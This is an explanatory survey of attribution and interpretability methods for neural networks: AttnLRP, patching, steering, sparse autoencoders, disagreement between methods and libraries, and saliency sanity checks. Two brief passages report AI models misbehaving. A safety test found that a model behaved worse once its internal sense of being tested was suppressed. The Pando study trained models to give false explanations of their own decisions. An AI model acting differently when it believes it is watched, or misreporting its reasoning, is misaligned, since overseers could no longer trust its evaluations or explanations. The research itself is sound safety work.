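With access to a model's internals, one backward pass can replace hundreds of queries, but the original LRP rules don't fit transformers. These models combine information from different tokens through attention. Each token gets a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The match between one token's query and another's key gives a score, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values:

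A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d), O = A·V

Here d is the length of a key. The original rules don't fit this layer because it multiplies the weights A by the values V, and both depend on the input.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adds rules for these operations. Suppose a token gives attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens with values of 4 and 8. The output is 3 + 2 = 5. If its relevance is also 5, the two terms have relevances of 3 and 2. The rule for products splits each term's relevance equally between its weight and its value, so the first token's weight and value get 1.5 each, and the second's get 1 each.

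The relevance of the weights then has to pass back through softmax. If x_i is a score, s_i the resulting weight and R_i the relevance of that weight, the score receives

x_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_j R_j)

Scores of 1.1 and 0 give roughly the weights in this example. The first score receives relevance of 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41, and the second receives 0. The negative sign is correct, because a higher first score would move weight from the value 8 to the value 4 and lower the output. The remaining relevance is lost, as it is at a bias, because softmax gives nonzero weights even when every score is zero. The attributions therefore don't have to add up to the logit.

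Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale each token's activations by their own spread. AttnLRP passes relevance through this rescaling unchanged, whereas a direct linear approximation would assign almost all of the relevance to a bias term.

An older method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. In the example, the two values would get 3 and 2. This ignores why the model attended to one token more than another.

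Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on LLaMA 2-7b by replacing tokens in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. The score is the area between the two curves, so random attributions get about 0 and higher is better. They also gave two other models questions about a passage and measured how often the token with the highest attribution was part of the correct answer.

| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia | Answer found, Mixtral 8x7b | Answer found, Flan-T5-XL |
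|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

AttnLRP scored about twice as high as Integrated Gradients on film reviews and more than twice as high on Wikipedia. A simpler method, which combines attention weights with their gradients, came close to AttnLRP on Wikipedia and tied with it on Flan-T5-XL.

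AttnLRP also takes little compute. Its memory-saving version needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. By comparison, removing tokens one at a time from a 1,000-token prompt takes about 1,000 forward passes. The LXT library implements AttnLRP. According to LXT's package page, LRP is patented and its free use is restricted, which matters to companies.

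### Does AttnLRP measure the effect of each word?

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that AttnLRP's results depend on the order of multiplication, because it splits relevance equally between the two factors of each product. For example, x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4) has an output of 24. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, the rule gives 12 to x3 and 6 to each of the others. If it computes x1·(x2·x3), the rule gives 12 to x1 and 6 to each of the others. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 8 to each input in both cases.

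They also used the language model BERT to compare attributions with the effect of removing each word separately. On short film reviews, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. On longer reviews, it was 0.26, 0.25 and 0.00. By this measure, ignoring the attention weights helped, at least for short texts. You and colleagues blame the softmax rule for AttnLRP's lower score.

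However, removing one word at a time misses words that can substitute for each other, like x1 and x2 in the three-input network. In You and colleagues' test, which removes words cumulatively in both orders, the single-word effects scored 3.14 on the longer reviews, well below AttnLRP's 6.36 and CP-LRP's 6.75. So a low correlation with single-word removal doesn't prove that an attribution is wrong. The near-zero correlations for Integrated Gradients are stronger evidence of a problem, because it also did badly on the cumulative test, scoring −0.72.

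*Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore the encoding of each token's position, and so lose the relevance that belongs to word order.

### From concept vectors to steering and sparse autoencoders

TCAV is one of a larger family of methods that look for meaningful directions in a model's activations. Another is the linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a sentence is about the past, from a layer's activations. A CAV is the direction of such a classifier's weights. An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, and the same is true of CAVs.

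A steering vector is a direction v that researchers add to the activations a while the model runs, to change its behaviour:

a′ = a + c·v

The number c sets the strength of steering. TCAV's sensitivity, ∇h(a)·v, is exactly the rate at which the output changes as c starts to rise from zero, so it predicts the effect of a tiny push. Steering applies a larger push and measures the result, which makes it a more direct test of whether a direction affects the output. However, a strong push can produce activations that the model never has in normal use.

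A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds many directions at once without labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as

a ≈ b + z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + z_n·d_n

The directions d_k and the offset b are the same for every text. Training keeps most of the amounts z_k at zero, so only a few directions are active at a time. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one recognisable concept, but as with other automatic methods, someone still has to work out what that concept is.

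Attribution can help choose what to change inside a model. Achtibat and colleagues gave Phi-1.5 the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it completed with "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, they found a unit in layer 17 that is active on texts about cold. When they switched that unit off and strongly amplified another associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store." Changing the units confirmed that they affect the output, which the attributions alone could only suggest.

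AI developers have used concept directions in safety tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, describes experiments that suppressed internal directions associated with the model recognising that it was being tested. In some cases the model then behaved worse. Suppressing a direction is closer to steering a model than to scoring the words of its prompt.

### Attribution inside the model

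Researchers also use activation patching to find which internal components produced an output. They run the model on two similar prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They copy one component's activation from the first run into the second and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris". Each component needs its own forward pass, so testing thousands of them is slow.

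Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a component with activation a in the run being changed and a* in the other run, the estimated effect on the output m is

(a* − a) · ∇m(a)

This is the gradient times the distance from a baseline, so saturation affects it too. If the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − a) and the experiment changes a from 2 to 0, the estimated effect is 0 instead of −1. The Integrated Gradients variant averages the gradient over points between the two runs. Here the average is ½, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives the correct effect, −1. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps a single backward pass but replaces the gradients with LRP's factors.

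TransformerLens and nnsight are libraries for this kind of experiment. They let the user read the activations at almost any point in the model, change them and continue the run, whereas attribution libraries return scores. TransformerLens rebuilds supported models in a common format with named access points. nnsight wraps existing PyTorch models, and Interpreto uses it to split them into two parts. With either library, the user still has to choose which component to change and work out what a direction means.

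Long prompts can exceed a tool's default limit. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TransformerLens sets a default limit of 2,048 tokens for the Qwen3 models, while the agent tasks in the study averaged 12,374 tokens. Patching also needs a second, nearly identical prompt, which is rarely available for real failures, so Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP instead.

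### Explaining real mistakes

Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures, mostly from small Qwen3 models, on tests of instruction-following, agent tasks, maths and coding. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. They then used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits.

In one case, a prompt asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, as it clearly did in a larger model, Qwen3-4B, but it did not in the smallest model. Ignoring relevant words in this way was the most common pattern on all four tests.

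The attributions showed a likely cause for most of the mistakes in instruction-following, agent tasks and coding. Many of the maths mistakes remained unexplained, because a list of influential words shows little about how a model carries out a calculation. For example, one model correctly wrote that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4 but then preferred "0" to "1" as a later digit.

The method also covered only about 200 of the 926 failures. Tan and colleagues couldn't find a suitable pair of tokens for the rest, partly because the replacement had to lead the model to a correct answer. People then judged whether the heatmaps explained the mistakes, but it is easier to find a plausible explanation when the mistake is already known. Stronger evidence is that masking an average of about two of the highest-ranked tokens was enough to change the model's choice.

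### Can attributions predict what a model will do?

One test of an attribution is whether it predicts the effect of removing parts of the prompt. *ContextCite* (2024) and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) measure this with the linear datamodeling score. The researcher removes random sets of sentences, adds up the attributions of the sentences that remain, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual log-probabilities. A perfect score may be impossible. For the three-input network, even the sensible attributions (½, ½, 0) score only 0.82 across all eight combinations of inputs.

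Predicting a model's decisions on new inputs is a harder test. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input had ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and each rule used one to four of them. Some copies learned to output their true rule, some gave no explanation, and some output a false rule based on other fields.

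A second language model, GPT-5.1, saw ten of a copy's decisions and had to work out the rule. In some conditions it also got the results of one interpretability method for the same ten inputs. A third model then applied the proposed rule to new inputs. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about 2 points:

| Information available | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
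|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the copy gave a true explanation, asking it worked best. When it gave a false explanation or none, gradients and RelP helped a little, but SAEs and circuit tracing, which maps the routes between a model's internal features, gave no reliable benefit.

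Gradients were better at showing which fields mattered than at revealing the exact rule. On a measure that rewards a proposed rule for naming the right fields and penalizes it for naming wrong ones, RelP scored 78.4 without explanations, compared with 61.6 for the ten decisions alone. The prediction gap was much smaller because the rules also contained thresholds, such as "risk above 70", which a score for each field doesn't reveal. Zhong and colleagues found that the SAE results mostly failed to distinguish fields the rule used from fields it ignored.

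Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that took a majority vote among all the rules of the right form that fitted the ten decisions. It had no access to the model's internals, but it scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three conditions, about the same as gradients. The program had an advantage because the form of the rules was built into it. Still, in this experiment, better use of ordinary outputs helped about as much as access to gradients. The rules were artificial and the model was small, so the results for SAEs may not carry over to larger models.

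### Why a prompt attribution doesn't explain a chain of reasoning

Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The final answer then depends mainly on that reasoning, so an attribution gives most of the credit to the reasoning tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) notes that the original evidence gets little credit even if the whole chain was based on it.

Suppose a prompt contains two facts, A and B, and the model writes one reasoning step before its answer. Attributing the answer directly gives 0.05 to A, 0.15 to B and 0.80 to the step, so B seems more important than A. But attributing the step gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. Passing the step's credit back to the prompt gives A a total of 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.77 and B 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.23, so A now seems more important.

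*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) combines attributions along such routes. This beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons in one set of tests, by an average of 11%. The tests removed parts of the input and measured the effect on the model's output. FlashTrace follows a limited number of steps back, and *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses slopes for finite changes, much as DeepLIFT does. In tests with a fact hidden in a long text, DeltaTrace found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace.

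These methods still explain only the text the model happened to generate. In the example, 0.9 is fact A's share of the credit for the probability of one reasoning step. Without A, the model might have generated a different step and still reached the same answer. Testing this requires removing A and having the model generate the rest again.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) does this for individual sentences of the reasoning. It compares the final answers from 100 continuations that include a sentence with the answers from continuations that replace it with a sentence of different meaning. The most influential sentences were usually those in which the model made a plan or backtracked from an earlier step. This method measures each sentence's effect on the answer directly, but testing a long chain of reasoning takes thousands of continuations.

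Reading a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable way to learn how it reached its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens serve to produce the final answer, and that training only on whether the answer is right does not specifically reward tokens that describe the computation accurately. An attribution can show that a sentence in the chain affected the answer, but the sentence may have had that effect for reasons other than what it means to a human reader.

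## Do different methods and libraries give the same answer?

Two methods often rank the features behind the same prediction differently, and two libraries can return different numbers under the same method name. Some disagreement between methods is unavoidable. In the three-input network, no set of three attributions can match the effects of removing each possible group of inputs.

### Sensitivity-n

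Ancona and colleagues turn this limit into a test, Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if the following holds for every set S of n features, where R_i is the attribution of feature i:

Σ_(i in S) R_i = f(x) − f(x with every feature in S set to zero)

When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a baseline of zero. When n is 1, it is the definition of occlusion, applied to one feature at a time. For the three-input network at (1, 1, 1), occlusion and Integrated Gradients pass at opposite ends:

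| n | Occlusion: (0, 0, 0) | Integrated Gradients: (½, ½, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds | Fails: removing x1 changes nothing, but x1 has ½ |
| 2 | Fails: removing x1 and x2 changes the output by 1, but they sum to 0 | Fails: removing x1 and x3 changes nothing, but they sum to ½ |
| 3 | Fails: the change is 1, the sum is 0 | Holds |

Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly. Sensitivity-1 requires each feature's attribution to equal the effect of removing that feature alone. Sensitivity-2 then requires the effect of removing any pair to equal the sum of the two separate effects, and larger sets add further conditions. Features that interact violate at least one of these conditions. In a linear model, removing a feature always changes the output by its weight times its value, and all the methods return exactly that number.

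Attributions can sum to the output change from removing any set of features even when the function is nonlinear, as long as the features don't interact. For example, setting features to zero in x1² + x2² at (3, 1) lowers the output by 9 for the first feature, 1 for the second and 10 for both. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both return (9, 1), which matches all three changes. Gradient times input returns (18, 2), which matches none of them.

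Because exact equality is impossible in real networks, Ancona and colleagues measured how well the two sides of the equation correlate. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random sets of features, then averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. The networks ranged from small classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to Inception V3, and two more classified film reviews.

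Occlusion did best for sets of a few features and got steadily worse as the sets grew. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP are better suited to larger groups. For example, on an image of a handwritten 0, Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty centre of the digit, and occlusion did not. When the researchers removed pixels in order of attribution, occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. Many centre pixels probably affected the output when removed together but not when removed separately.

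DeepLIFT gave nearly the same results as Integrated Gradients except on the LSTM, which multiplies values together, an operation this version of DeepLIFT handles badly. All the methods agreed on the other, shallow film-review network, so each word contributed about the same amount whatever its context. On Inception V3, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the score, so red and blue pixels may not reliably show evidence for and against a class in a network of that size.

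The test has two limits. Correlation ignores scale, so attributions that are all twice as large as they should be score just as well. The researchers also scaled the pixels to run from −1 to 1, so a "removed" pixel became mid-grey instead of black.

### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. All but one thought the raw values could not be compared across methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

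The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain a loan decision:

- Method A: debt −0.5, income 0.4, age 0.1, savings 0.05
- Method B: debt 0.6, age 0.3, income 0.2, savings 0.1

| Measure | What it computes | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0.33 |
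| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation of the two full rankings by size | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all feature pairs in the same order | 0.83 |

The same two explanations score anywhere from 0 to 1, so a figure for "agreement" means little without the name of the measure.

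Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values), plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their estimated risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. For a news classifier, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored superpixels, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

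Feature agreement looked better on COMPAS, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the score can't fall below 0.6, and two random lists average 0.71.

On COMPAS, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but every pairing across these two groups disagreed strongly. The first group measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. As the investment example showed, these can rank features in opposite orders even in a linear model, so this part of the disagreement can occur without any method being faulty.

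In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When they saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. The reasons they gave were mostly a method's theory or publication date, its fit with their own intuition, or a habit of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data. Relying on intuition is risky because an accurate explanation of a flawed model should look wrong.

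Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% (12 people) had no principled approach.

### More recent measurements

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on a language model that sorts medical abstracts into categories without having been trained on them. For each pair of methods, it computed the Jaccard index of their 20 highest-ranked tokens, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.27, which for two sets of equal size means sharing about 43% of their tokens. SHAP and LIME agreed most, at 0.31, and SHAP agreed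 least with a method based on attention, at 0.19.

| Category | Average Jaccard index | Abstracts in the category that the model recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Neoplasms (tumours) | 0.33 | 85.7% |
| Digestive | 0.30 | 76.7% |
| Cardiovascular | 0.28 | 84.2% |
| Nervous system | 0.24 | 74.5% |
| General | 0.17 | 6.0% |

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that agreement rises with the model's accuracy, and suggest that fragmented explanations could warn of an unreliable prediction. But each Jaccard figure comes from a single abstract, and the model classified all five correctly, including the "general" one, which is far too little evidence to establish the link. Some of the disagreement may also be because occlusion measured the change in a probability, while the gradient method used a logit.

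Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models that made the same prediction. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the top three features, though only 8.0% shared none of them. In census data, a person's sex could be among the top three for logistic regression but not for XGBoost, a tree-based model. A fairness audit would then flag only one of the models, even though both explanations could be right.

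### One method in several libraries

When the settings match, libraries usually agree. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* compares innsight with Captum, Zennit, iNNvestigate, SHAP and the original DeepLIFT package on 1,600 small, untrained networks. Most results matched to within a millionth. The exceptions were:

- Integrated Gradients: The DeepLIFT package takes the gradient at the middle of each step, while innsight and Zennit take it at the end. With ten steps on the three-input network, the first choice gives x1 exactly 0.5 and the second gives 0.4.
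- DeepLIFT: Results differed by up to 0.001 in networks with tanh units, because of rounding errors where those units had levelled off.
- DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several baselines: SHAP handles max pooling differently from Captum and innsight.
- LRP's alpha-beta rule: iNNvestigate splits biases into positive and negative parts differently, which caused large discrepancies in networks with biases.

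The last difference matters most in practice, because most trained networks have biases and more steps won't remove it.

Those tests used shallow networks with common layers. The documentation for tangermeme, a library for models of biological sequences, shows the effect of an unusual layer. Its page *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* compares tangermeme's version of DeepLIFT with Captum's on a network that predicts where a protein binds to DNA. The two libraries gave identical attributions for the network's simpler output, the total amount of binding.

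The other output combines 1,000 scores through a custom operation. DeepLIFT code typically looks up each operation in a list of known nonlinear ones and treats anything else as linear. The custom operation wasn't on tangermeme's list, so the sum of the attributions differed from the change in output by 0.66 to 1.40. Adding the operation to the list cut the error to about a ten-millionth. Tangermeme had printed a warning, but users of a library without one would have to run the completeness check to notice the error.

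That check can also raise a false alarm. DNA models often need a correction because one letter at a position excludes the other three. Captum calculates its convergence delta after applying this correction, so it reported errors of about 2.3 to 3.8 for correct attributions.

### Settings that change the picture

Captum's *DeepLift* page lists a setting, `multiply_by_inputs`, that is on by default. Turning it off returns the multipliers without multiplying them by each input's distance from the baseline. This can change which input ranks first. In the Captum example from the section on libraries, the attributions were about −0.59, −1.55 and −1.01, so x2 had the largest effect. The multipliers are −2, −3 and −4, so x3 ranks first when the setting is off.

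Libraries also differ in whether they explain a logit or a probability. A word that only lowers a rival class's logit gets credit only if the library explains the probability. By default, innsight explains the value before the final activation function, but many other tools explain whatever number the model returns.

Some differences appear only when the user draws the map. The original saliency method takes the absolute value of the gradient, which hides evidence against the class. Colour images have three values per pixel, and attributions of 3, −3 and 0 add up to 0 if the user keeps the signs and 6 if the user drops them. For a network that combines a photograph of a skin lesion with ten facts about the patient, innsight scales the colours of the two parts separately, so the same red can stand for very different amounts in each part.

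A published setting can still be ambiguous. *Feature salience* (2026) reports using Captum 0.7.0 with default values, a zero baseline for SHAP, and Zennit's LRP with α = 2 and β = −1. The version number lets a reader look up the defaults, but β = −1 is meant for the formula with a plus sign before β. For the earlier unit with contributions of 6 and −2, a reader who uses the formula with a minus sign gets 8 and 4 instead of 8 and −4. This error triples the total and turns evidence against the class into evidence for it.

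### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, and fill it in for an illustrative case of Integrated Gradients:

| What to state | Their example |
|---|---|
| Model and the number explained | ResNet-50, logit of the predicted class |
| What counts as a feature, and any changes made for display | Pixels |
| Baseline | The image, blurred with a width of 30 pixels |
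| What "absent" means, or how the method perturbs the input | Replacement by the single baseline |
| Path or sampling plan | Straight line, 200 steps |
| Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Completeness, implementation invariance and four others hold |
| Approximation error, sample size and random seeds | Error below 1%, compared with 2,000 steps |
| Whether the map changes when the network's weights or training labels are randomised | It does for the weights |
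| One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Insertion score of 0.74; maximum sensitivity of 0.18 |
| Known weaknesses that may apply | Saturation; unrealistic images along the path |

The example omits whether the map shows signed values and how it combines the colour channels, though the second item includes both. No item includes the library and its version, or the LRP rule used in each layer. The differences in bias handling alone are a good reason to add them.

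### Wrong answers or different questions?

Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may lead methods to produce "differently false explanations". Sarpong and Commey think most reported disagreements arise simply because the methods compute different quantities. They advise checking that two methods explain the same output and features, use the same baseline and definition of an absent feature, and have small approximation errors before concluding that the methods truly disagree.

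*GRANITE* (2026) also traces disagreement to how methods hide features and how they credit interactions. Different ways of hiding features can cause disagreement on their own. Suppose a model's output is x1, and x2 is an exact copy of x1, with 0 and 1 equally likely. At (1, 1), the output is ½ above its average. If a Shapley method fills in each hidden input independently of the visible ones, x1 gets ½ and x2 gets 0. If it fills them in based on the visible inputs, each gets ¼. Both results are correct, but the first describes which input the model uses, and the second describes which inputs carry information about its output.

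This reading does not justify every difference, because an implementation that violates its method's definition is wrong whatever question the user had in mind. For the three-input network, occlusion correctly gives (0, 0, 0). DeepLIFT also gives (0, 0, 0) if the library misses the ReLU, but that is a bug, because DeepLIFT's attributions should add up to 1.

Sarpong and Commey also go too far when they argue that disagreement between methods with different settings reflects only those settings. If features don't interact, occlusion and Integrated Gradients with the same baseline give identical attributions, so any difference beyond numerical error is evidence that features interact. In the three-input network, occlusion gives x1 an attribution of 0 and Integrated Gradients gives it ½, because x2 can take the place of x1.

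*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, warns that explanations can agree closely and still all be wrong. For example, epsilon-LRP and gradient times input agree in ReLU networks when ε is negligible, but at (1, 1, 1) both assign zero attribution to x1 and x2, even though the output depends on them.

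## Do the explanations reflect what the network computes?

Explanation methods can agree and all be wrong, so researchers need tests other than agreement to judge faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the network computes. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a large image network, so these tests are indirect. Researchers randomize the network's weights and check whether the attribution map changes, remove highly ranked features and check whether the output drops, or train a network for which they know some of the correct attributions.

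### Scrambling the network

A map that explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has only memorised its training data and does no better than chance on new images.

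| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changes | The map changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | The map hardly changes | The map changes but still marks most of the digit |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | The map looks similar, but the signs are scrambled | The map looks similar, but the signs change |

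For Integrated Gradients, the result of the weight-randomization test depends on whether the researcher keeps the signs of the attributions. On Inception v3, the rank correlation between the original and new signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the correlation stayed much higher, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

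The outline remains visible because the formula multiplies by the image's pixel values. In a handwritten digit, the black background still gets zero attribution, and the random attributions on the remaining pixels show the digit's shape. A person could therefore easily mistake an untrained network's map for a sensible explanation.

Plain gradients can show the edges in a picture even if the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues consider a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In a uniform area, all the nearby units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some units are active and others are not, so the gradient varies. The maps from Guided Backpropagation closely resembled the output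 of an edge detector, which uses no network.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a bug in the 2018 code that kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even after the early layers were randomized. The main finding still held after the correction, because the maps didn't change when only the last layer was randomized.

### Why some backward rules ignore the last layers

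Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in many other methods that modify backpropagation, including LRP's alpha-beta rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition and PatternAttribution. DeepLIFT was the only method of this kind that passed. The epsilon rule with a negligible ε also avoids this failure, because in ReLU networks it equals the gradient times the input.

The cause is easiest to see in the z⁺ rule, which is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. Each unit divides its relevance into nonnegative shares for the units below. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one quarter to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the left unit, and one of "dog" with all of it on the right.

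| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 5 | (0.516, 0.484) | (0.484, 0.516) |
| 10 | (0.5005, 0.4995) | (0.4995, 0.5005) |

After ten layers the two explanations are practically the same. Each layer divides relevance using a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The last layers decide between the classes, but they can then change only the strength or the sign of the map.

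Their measurements on 200 ImageNet photographs match the theory. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class using SSIM (structural similarity), a score that is 1 for identical images. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge in this way and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

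DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. LRP with the usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1 includes negative relevance but still converged in their tests.

Mixing LRP rules by depth helps only partly. With the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones, the maps for VGG-16 responded to the last layers, but mostly whole regions brightened or dimmed while the fine details stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the combination didn't solve the problem. Zennit's EpsilonPlus composite combines rules in this way, so it is worth comparing its maps for two different classes before relying on the details.

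The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, whose matrices can have negative entries. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a broader theory that covers it. Sixt and colleagues say that ignoring the last layers may be harmless in some applications. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, simple local features indicate the disease, and the picture has no second object to confuse with the first.

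### Objections to the randomisation test

A method can pass the weight test by producing noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to the formula for SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of maps A and B within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. The random-noise "method" that iNNvestigate includes as a control would therefore pass. Plain gradients in deep networks are also noisy, which helps them in this test.

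A method can also fail for a good reason. If the early layers don't respond to a feature, no later layer can use it, whatever its weights, and an accurate map must give that feature zero before and after the scrambling. In the three-input network, keeping the first layer and randomising the last gives

f = b + c·ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

with random numbers b and c. Between the baseline (0, 0, 0) and the input (1, 1, 1), Integrated Gradients returns (−c/2, −c/2, 0). Apart from its scale and sign, this is the original answer of (½, ½, 0) for any nonzero c. A researcher who rescales the maps and drops the signs will find no change at all and reject a correct explanation.

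Binder and colleagues saw the same effect in large networks. When they randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, a lake surface and a patch of grass that had been irrelevant stayed irrelevant. Randomising one layer of a ResNet may change little because of the network's shortcut connections. In a ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

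The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested networks on pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. Other findings have held up better. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the explanations from DeepLIFT and from all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified changed when the network's weights were randomized.

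Binder and colleagues tested explanation methods by blurring the highest-ranked patches of an image and measuring the drop in the class's probability. They report that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Several of them helped invent LRP, but the two tests do conflict. One possible explanation comes from Sixt and colleagues, who note that ImageNet photographs usually show objects of a single class. On such pictures, any map that marks the object will do well on the blurring test, even if the map would be the same for every class.

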